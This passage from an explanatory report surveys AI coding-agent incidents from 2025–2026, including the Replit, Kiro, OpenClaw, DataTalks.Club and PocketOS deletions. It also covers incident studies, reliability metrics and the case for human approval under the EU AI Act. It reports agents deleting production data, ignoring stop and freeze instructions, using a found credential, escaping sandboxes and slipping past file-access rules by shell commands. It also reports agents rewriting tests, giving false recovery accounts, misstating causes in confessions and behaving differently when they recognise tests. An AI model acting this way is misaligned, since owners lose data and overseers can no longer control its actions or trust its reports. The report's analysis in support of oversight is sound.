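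Like PocketOS, DataTalks.Club recovered its data from a copy its cloud provider kept, which the customer could not see. Grigorev writes that he relied too heavily on Claude and on backups he had never fully tested, and he does not blame the agent. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The owner and the press disagree most about an outage at Amazon. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment."

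Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China, and that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

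The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests, since both concern permissions. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees cited in Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that changes of this kind normally needed a second person's approval, but that the engineers involved did not have to get it. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, which makes it sound as though the agent got around a working control, whereas the employees said the control did not apply.

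Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete it, but Amazon's statement doesn't address why Kiro tried to fix a fault by deleting the environment, or whether an engineer would have done the same.

It is also unclear whether anyone approved the change. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention" and, in a remark quoted by The Stack, called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The engineer had either turned the prompts off or approved one without stopping the deletion. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, though The Stack notes that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

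Employees also described a second, earlier incident, which three of them linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

### The OpenClaw inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, could see the damage happening but could not stop it from her phone, whereas the owners in the other cases learned of the damage only after it was done. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She had asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed.

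The agent began deleting emails and kept going after Yue sent several messages telling it to stop. She wrote on X that she ran to the computer to shut it down by hand.

Yue said the setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was far bigger, and the conversation grew so long that the harness condensed it and dropped her instruction to wait for approval. Her human checkpoint existed only as a sentence in that conversation. Anthropic's documentation warns of the same weakness in Claude Code. The condensing does not explain why the agent was slow to obey her later messages telling it to stop, which were recent. An agent partway through a series of tool calls may not receive a new message until the series ends, which would account for the delay, though Yue's posts do not establish this.

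Crane's post lists a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. According to Crane, a Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in the feature meant to stop the agent from acting.

### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Many news reports repeated the reply, which Crane presented as "the agent on the record, in writing." Replit's agent similarly told Lemkin that it had deleted the database "without permission during an active code and action freeze" (quoted by Wang and colleagues) and that it had panicked.

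The model generates these replies as it does any other output, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. It can draw on the earlier text, including its instructions, its tool calls and any reasoning it wrote out at the time, but nothing ensures that the reply correctly describes what led to the earlier action. When an upset owner asks about a destroyed database, an apology is a very likely continuation, whatever the cause was. Live Science makes a similar point and adds that studies have found agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will please the user.

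Some parts of the PocketOS agent's confession can be checked against records. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of its tool calls would show whether it had. It also wrote that it had run a destructive command nobody asked for, which Railway's records support. The confession adds no evidence to those records. No log can confirm the agent's claim that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. Abdelwahab's post also describes the agent as having judged deletion a reasonable step, but the only evidence it gives is the agent's actions.

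The PocketOS confession is also wrong, or at least imprecise, about the agent's instructions. The rule it quotes forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway's API is not a git command. The agent plainly broke the spirit of the rule, but its claim to have violated every principle makes the instructions sound more complete than the quoted rule was. A company that took the confession at face value might miss that the rule didn't mention databases.

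The other two cases give stronger reasons not to trust these statements. Replit's agent made a factual error about whether the data could be restored. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. If her explanation is right, the instruction was no longer in the conversation when the agent started deleting, so the agent had lost the instruction rather than disobeyed it, and its reply misstated the cause. Schwartz made the mistake of trusting such a statement in *Mata*, when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

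Text that an agent writes before it acts is more useful than text it writes afterward, even if it is no more certain to reflect the true cause of the action. Claude's remark about `terraform destroy` gave Grigorev a chance to object, whereas the confession Crane got from his agent came after the deletion, when he could no longer prevent it.

### Later incidents of 2026

The deletions reported since July have much weaker documentation. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports the deletion and the agent's apology as fact, while *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged. TechRadar published both articles, so the second does little to confirm the first.

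In October an agent reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the agent had access to the production server ("production" may mean the making of the programme here) and that the show could not air. If the report is accurate, this is the worst loss of the group relative to what was recovered, because months of editing were lost. The "reportedly" in the headline matters, however, because the first reports on PocketOS also described a permanent loss and were out of date within days.

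Reports also attribute a database loss in July to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model. At PocketOS, the token and the missing delay mattered at least as much as the model. The attribution includes no comparable details about the July case, so the table omits it.

| Incident | What the agent had been told | What it could reach | Whether anyone was asked to approve | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
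| Replit, July 2025 | To change nothing during a code freeze | The production database | No | The database, by a rollback the agent had called impossible |
| Kiro, December 2025 | To fix a fault | Whatever its engineer could, which was more than intended | No second person; unclear whether Kiro asked the engineer | The service, after about 13 hours |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | To suggest deletions and wait for agreement | A real email inbox | No, despite the instruction | Unclear |
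| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | To delete only the new duplicates | The whole production system, through Terraform | Not formally; the owner saw the command announced and let it run | The database, after about 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | To do a routine staging task, under a rule against destructive git commands | All of the company's Railway account, through a token it found | Not by Railway; unclear for Cursor | All the data, according to Railway, after two days or more |
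| Developer's files, September 2026 | Unclear | At least 48,000 files | Unclear | Unclear |
| Swedish television season, October 2026 | Unclear | The production server | Apparently not; the report calls the agent unsupervised | Reportedly nothing in time for broadcast |

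## What causes these failures and how reliability is measured

Seven incidents are too few to show which causes are common, and several accounts leave out what the owner had told the agent. Researchers have since assembled hundreds of reports, which are good evidence of how these failures happen, but only controlled tests or records of ordinary use can show how often they happen.

### Causes in 290 reports of misused files

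Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages, where people report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. In the final set, 158 reports describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it caused harm. The researchers worked out their categories by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

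Researchers found that the model contributed to the failure in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's requests in 105. The categories overlap because a bad command usually does damage only if the model issues it, the harness runs it and nobody stops it.

The most common fault in the model was pursuing the wrong goal, which accounted for 76 reports. The agent took a different kind of action from the one the user wanted, such as deleting files it should have archived or rewriting a test so that faulty code would pass. In another 50 reports, the agent had the right task but the wrong scope. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. Some errors were purely technical. An agent trying to remove a file named "~" deleted the user's home directory, because an unescaped tilde is command-line shorthand for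 that directory.

Agents failed to follow instructions in two ways. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28, the instruction was lost in compaction. This is when the harness condenses a conversation that has grown too long for the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Summer Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her emails. A better model may ignore fewer instructions, but it still can't follow one that the harness has dropped.

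Many harness failures came from rules that blocked one way of accessing a file but not another. A rule might stop the agent from opening a file with the harness's reading tool, and the agent would then print the same file with a shell command (77 reports). Filters for dangerous commands have a similar weakness because they check the text of a command rather than its effect. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual deletion command, won't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

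Strict rules caused trouble too, because people turned them off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the permission prompt gave too little information to judge the command.

The harness was a more common cause than the model partly because of where the reports came from. Someone who finds a hole in a harness's permission rules has a good reason to file an issue with its developers, while someone whose agent misread a request may just retype it. The count of causes also includes the 83 weaknesses, which had not hurt anyone. Still, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioners' records in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and similarly concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system.

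An AI system can fail even when each component does roughly what its designers intended. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the resulting repair is wrong.

### What happened afterwards

Zhong and colleagues analyzed outcomes using only the 207 reports with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and excluded unknown values from each calculation. Overwriting was the most common outcome at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

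Of the reports where the researchers knew whether recovery was possible, 23% involved total loss and 17% partial loss, so 40% were unrecoverable. Users could recover easily in 31%, for example from Git, and with substantial effort in 29%.

In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results or recovery steps that did not exist. Owners therefore cannot count on the agent to report a problem.

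Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that covered detection, later in 10%, and not at all in 8%. The last group is known only because security researchers found the leaks. People cannot report damage they have not noticed, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher.

### Twelve kinds of failure in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied a broader range of failures. They searched two public incident databases containing 3,754 records in total and kept 695 in which a deployed system failed in its interactions with people. They use "agent" loosely, so the collection includes voice assistants, companion chatbots and a Tesla on Autopilot. In 453 incidents autonomy was low, so the user took part in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242 the system took the lead, and people delegated, approved or watched.

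The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident can count under several.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| The user cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| An error goes unnoticed until it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 |
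| People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 63 | 25 |
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over repeated use | 43 | 13 |
| The user comes to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |
| Authority granted for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
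| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| The user cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |

All 12 kinds of failure occur at both low and high autonomy, but they take different forms. At low autonomy, a failure of repair might be a false statement that keeps returning after it is corrected. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted three days. At high autonomy, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

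Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop or undo depends critically on how the agent is deployed, not only on the model. The deployment determines how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether the system keeps what is needed to undo the agent's actions. The Operator agent that bought eggs would have returned a list of prices if its deployment had allowed it only to report.

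The incidents illustrate this argument but don't test it, because no one ran the same model on the same task under two arrangements. The high-autonomy cases also come mostly from later years, so the comparison can't separate the effect of autonomy from that of newer products. Most of the incidents used to build the categories were low-autonomy, so it is less surprising that the high-autonomy incidents needed no new category.

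An Anthropic test called Siren provides better evidence for the argument. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Simple changes to the deployment reduced how often the models reached outside by up to 96%. Among other changes, they recommend describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. The setting was artificial, but the comparison separates the effect of the deployment from that of the model.

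### Why neither collection gives a rate

As with the court cases, nobody knows how many opportunities for failure there were. Zhong and colleagues have 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but that would suggest Claude Code is more dangerous only if people had used the two equally, for similar work, and reported problems equally often. The finding that 40% of losses were unrecoverable is also limited to losses that somebody thought worth reporting, and people complain more about a lost project than about a file they restored in a minute.

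To estimate how many incidents their search had missed, Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over. They found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant records and found roughly three-quarters of those in the databases. Failures that companies caught internally, or that nobody noticed, rarely enter the databases.

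Self-driving car tests show why failure counts should be compared with the amount of use. Companies testing the cars in California reported each time a car left autonomous mode and how far their cars drove. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 of these events from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies ranked in a different order by total events than by events per mile. For AI agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or number of tool calls, which incident databases rarely record.

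AI developers do have such figures for their own products. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported finding one class of unwanted behaviour, aimed at completing the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a completion is one model output, a session of 300 rounds could still have up to a 3% chance of containing such behaviour. The 0.01% figure covers only behaviour that the monitoring detected.

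### Why average success hides unreliability

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of *k* attempts succeed is

*P*(all succeed) = *p*ᵏ,

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. For eight attempts this is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. An agent that looks 90% reliable will therefore fail at least once in eight attempts more often than not. Benchmarks that count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds go in the opposite direction, and would give this agent a score of almost 100%.

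The same formula applies to harm. If each action has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the chance of completing 1,000 actions without harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each action is 99.99% safe, that chance rises to about 90%. A 99% chance of completing all 1,000 without harm requires each action to be about 99.999% safe.

Real errors are seldom independent, and how they are related affects an agent's reliability over repeated attempts. Two agents can both average 90% even if one has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the other always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on about 43% of tasks and the second on 90%. When the chance of success varies from task to task, the share of tasks an agent completes on all *k* attempts is at least *p*ᵏ, where *p* is its average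 success rate. The second agent is also easier to manage, because its owner can learn which ten tasks to give to a person.

Harmful actions can cluster as well. If an agent averages one harmful action per 1,000, most 1,000-action sessions may contain one or two, or 99 sessions in 100 may be clean and the other may contain a hundred. Clustering is likely when an early mistake affects everything that follows. After Alexey Grigorev's agent restored the old Terraform state file, each later step that relied on it started from the wrong list of servers.

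An average over all actions can also mislead because most actions can't destroy anything. If 990 of 1,000 tool calls only read files and the other ten can delete them, one harmful call in 1,000 is one in ten of the calls that can delete files.

Backup checks are also weaker when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1% of those actions. The joint miss rate stays at 10% if they always miss the same ones. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying reliabilities without evidence that failures are independent.

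### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent's own report that it has finished is a poor measure of success. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the problem in only 44% of them, according to an external check. Even a correct external check gives only an average success rate.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure what the average leaves out. The paper first circulated in February 2026, and the later conference version covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The paper divides reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in all, each scored from 0 to 1 (higher is better).

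| Part | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether the actions come in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, as a share of normal accuracy |
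| | Environment | The same share after changes to data formats or tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | The same share after a rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the result, using squared errors |
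| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

For outcome consistency, the researchers take an agent's success rate *p* on each task, calculate (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it or always fails it, so the measure separates consistency from ability. Four successes in five runs score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. With only five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still score about 0.2 on average.

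The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the GAIA validation set, which has 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, which simulates customer service and lets an agent change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the requests, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Afterwards they asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

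Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but varied the order. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request.

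Calibration improved noticeably, but that did not always make failures easier to identify. An agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its owner can't tell which results to check. Agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

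The headline finding is less discouraging for failures like these database deletions. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because averaging can hide rare disasters. The safety score is 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity, so an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still score 0.99. Measured separately, safety had improved. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

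These results depend on two benchmarks, one harness for each, and a language model that judged the safety violations. None of the tasks gave an agent access to a company's live database. The study is therefore good evidence that accuracy and consistency can change independently, but it provides little evidence of how often a current coding agent would delete something important.

### Whether better models remove the problem

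Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater accuracy does not guarantee reliability, because two models with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They accept that a model that never made a mistake would also be perfectly consistent, but say current models are far from that point. The newest models were released after their tests, and the developers' own results show large improvements in some of the behaviour that led to the deletions.

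The PocketOS agent used a credential it had found outside its task, and Anthropic now tests for similar behavior. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that the new model escaped its sandbox less often in controlled tests. The improvement applies beyond the restricted Mythos line, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the generally available Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with added safeguards.

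O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models still escaped in a fifth to a third of cases, though they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so ordinary work should offer fewer opportunities to misbehave. But even a low rate adds up. If an agent had, for example, a 3% chance of misusing each opportunity, independent of the others, it would have about even odds of misusing at least one of 23 opportunities.

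OpenAI's recent models did not improve steadily. According to the system card for GPT-5.6, which describes its safety tests, the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. In a test based on a real incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards used in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI's safety overview also found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace settings.

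A good score on one test may not carry over to another. According to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, destructive actions had fallen to 0.8% from 25% two generations earlier. Yet in Siren, recent Claude models still reached outside their sandboxes fairly often. The results don't conflict, because the two tests measure different behaviour, but a company that read only the first might give an agent too much access. A perfect score on a test modelled on a past incident has a similar weakness, because the developer already knows what to train against.

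Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes all these figures harder to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The audit was separate from the sandbox test, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed behaviour. If models act more carefully when they detect a test, the published failure rates understate how often they fail in ordinary work. Records from real use would help to settle this if they included the number of tasks as well as the failures.

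Better models should reduce wrong goals, wrong scope and ignored instructions, which account for much of the model's share in the 290 reports. They should also make weak harness rules matter less, since a gap in the rules causes an accident only when an agent takes a harmful action that the rules fail to block. Better models do not by themselves restore instructions lost in compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, and has given GPT-6 Astra a way to keep notes in Codex when the context window fills, which should help if the notes include the user's prohibitions.

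Improvement also changes how people use agents. If a new model causes a tenth as many accidents per task and people give it twenty times as many tasks, the number of accidents doubles.

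## The case for a person approving consequential actions

Even a much better agent will sometimes issue a command that its owner would have refused, and the simplest remedy is to ask the owner first. Few supporters of human approval want the agent to ask before every tool call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each step of a long task. It calls for people to make decisions at defined points, chosen based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

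### Why ask a person

Some actions cannot be undone, so any check has to happen before the agent acts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists reversibility, scope, confidence, cost and novelty as factors to weigh before interrupting an agent, and says that irreversible actions "always warrant approval". Testing an agent before release cannot replace that approval. Developers build agents for tasks that nobody has spelled out, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so no test can cover every sequence of actions. PocketOS, for example, could hardly have tested what its agent would do with a token that nobody expected it to find.

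A person also tends to know things the agent does not. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes human oversight as necessary where a decision needs "human authority, contextual judgment, or clarification of intent." The deletion request at PocketOS contained only an identifier, but anyone at the company who learned that a routine staging task was about to delete a storage volume would have known that nobody had asked for the deletion.

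Sometimes the agent should ask even earlier, when it first gets stuck. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person. The best policy is to ask after a set number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty assigned to asking. In one example the agent asks at once if the penalty is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. The PocketOS agent similarly lacked a working credential, and it kept searching. The danger was in what the search turned up, though continuing looks sensible if the only drawback of a search is the time it takes.

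The person approving an action does not always have more context than the agent. Alexey Grigorev let `terraform destroy` run because he had not noticed that Claude had restored an old state file, although the agent's session record included this. Reviewers need relevant information to judge a request well, so *Agent-Native Applications* makes providing it part of the pause.

Nobody can sue or dismiss an AI agent, so some person or company has to answer for what it does. Requiring approval in advance gives them a chance to refuse, whereas a log read afterwards mostly helps to settle whom to blame. Courts rely on the same idea when they hold lawyers responsible for the filings they sign. But the argument works only if the approver can judge the request. Someone who approves a command they can't interpret takes on the blame without gaining much control. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the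 burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have few tools for it.

Finally, a brief pause for approval might prevent a much greater loss. At PocketOS, a minute's delay would have been trivial compared with two days without recent data. But every pause slows work, and such losses are rare. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode, which removes most prompts, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The most active developers may have been the most likely to switch, so the prompts might not account for the whole difference. Still, the delays add up, so the argument supports requiring approval only before some actions.

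### What companies ask for

Anthropic's support for human approval carries weight because the company otherwise argues that automatic review is safer. In the announcement that made auto mode the default, it wrote that for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself." An experiment in the same announcement gives a reason to doubt this advice, since paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice still makes sense if people read more carefully when they review only a few important changes, or if their review is added to the classifier's. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft would also send only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

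After their accidents, some owners required human review before an action, as with Amazon's peer review and Grigorev's reading of every Terraform plan. Others added safeguards that help even if nobody reviews the request, such as Railway's delay on deletions and Replit's separation of databases.

Amazon's rule brings in a second person, which a permission prompt does not. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever approves an action should not be someone who benefits from it. A developer who wants to finish a task has more reason to click "allow" than a colleague does.

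### The oversight duty in European law

The European Union has turned part of this view into law. Its AI Act, published in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and one of those duties is human oversight. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers (the developers) to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The people in charge must be able to:

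- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 does not create a general duty to approve each action. It requires advance confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses.

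Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the article names. It matters for approval because a person who approves out of habit isn't really checking the action. The provider has to help overseers "remain aware" of the bias, which is a weaker requirement than showing that they resist it. A warning in the manual might be enough for awareness. It is harder to say whether a warning would be enough for the "effective" oversight in the article's first paragraph, and developers have little official guidance on this so far.

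That shortage of guidance helps to explain why the duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards on how companies can comply. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

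Even then, most workplace agents will fall outside the duty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the list in Annex III is exhaustive and that whether a system falls under it depends on the system's intended purpose. The table shows how the list and the draft's examples apply to agents at work.

| What the provider intends the agent to do | Does the duty reach it? |
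|---|---|
| Screen job applicants or evaluate workers | Generally yes |
| Score the creditworthiness of individuals | Generally yes |
| Help a judge research a case | Generally yes |
| Draft briefs for a law firm | No, since the list covers help for courts and arbitrators |
| Write code and run commands for a software company | No, unless the agent is meant for a listed use |
| Control fire alarms in a cloud data centre | Yes, if a member state has designated the operator a critical entity |
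| Handle trouble tickets or optimise the network there | No, since neither has a direct safety function |

A provider can exempt a system on the list if it does only narrow procedural or preparatory work and does not profile people, but adding a human approver is not enough on its own. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, a hiring system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even where a manager formally makes the decision. The draft guidelines also treat a group of agents that work together towards a listed purpose as one system, so a company cannot avoid the duty by splitting the work among them.

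The agents that deleted data at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club were doing general software work, which the list does not appear to cover. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and losing a database threatens those only in some cases. Human approval will therefore remain voluntary for most companies that use coding agents.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A company that makes this choice needs a rule for when to ask, and a short calculation provides one. Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a chance *p* of being harmful and would cause a loss *L* if it were. If the action simply runs, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person reviews it and stops a harmful action with probability *d* (1 minus the miss rate), the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but the company also pays *c*, the cost of asking. Asking is cheaper overall when

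*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

The cost *c* of a review includes the reviewer's time and the work wasted when the reviewer refuses a harmless action. For example, if an engineer costs $60 an hour and spends 18 seconds on a prompt, the time costs $0.30. If the engineer also refuses one harmless action in a hundred, and each refusal wastes $20 of work, that adds an average of about $0.20 per review, so *c* is about $0.50.

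For *d*, take the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment. The other numbers in these two examples are invented:

| | Deletion in production | Routine command |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Loss, *L* | $200,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss prevented, *p* × *L* × *d* | $27.20 | about $0.001 |
| Cost of asking, *c* | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Decision | Ask | Do not ask |

Even a poor reviewer is worth consulting about the deletion. At these values of *d* and *c*, asking is worth its cost whenever *p* × *L* exceeds about $3.70, so a $200,000 deletion justifies a prompt unless the chance of harm is below roughly one in 54,000. But a worthwhile prompt can still leave most of the risk in place. Here the review lowers the expected loss from $200 to only $172.80, so a company that relied on it alone would remain badly exposed.

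The calculation also shows why supporters of approval emphasize reversibility. If a tested backup cut the loss from $200,000 to $500, the prompt would prevent only about seven cents of expected loss and would no longer be worth it. By the same test, Roitman's advice to seek approval for every irreversible action is too broad, because it can include actions such as deleting a worthless scratch file.

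Nobody knows *p* and *L* exactly, so engineers use rougher categories. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that sorts actions by reversibility and impact. It first blocks actions that a rule forbids, then allows those that a rule marks as low-risk, and sends only the rest to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would reserve human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Irreversibility and high impact suggest a large *L*, and novelty and low confidence suggest a higher *p*.

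Even these categories leave room for disagreement. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label 125 proposed agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a company has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before it can write the rules.

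### How extra prompts weaken review

Each prompt uses up some of the attention that later ones need. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The rule so far leaves out this effect because it treats *d* as fixed, which makes adding a prompt whenever in doubt look safe.

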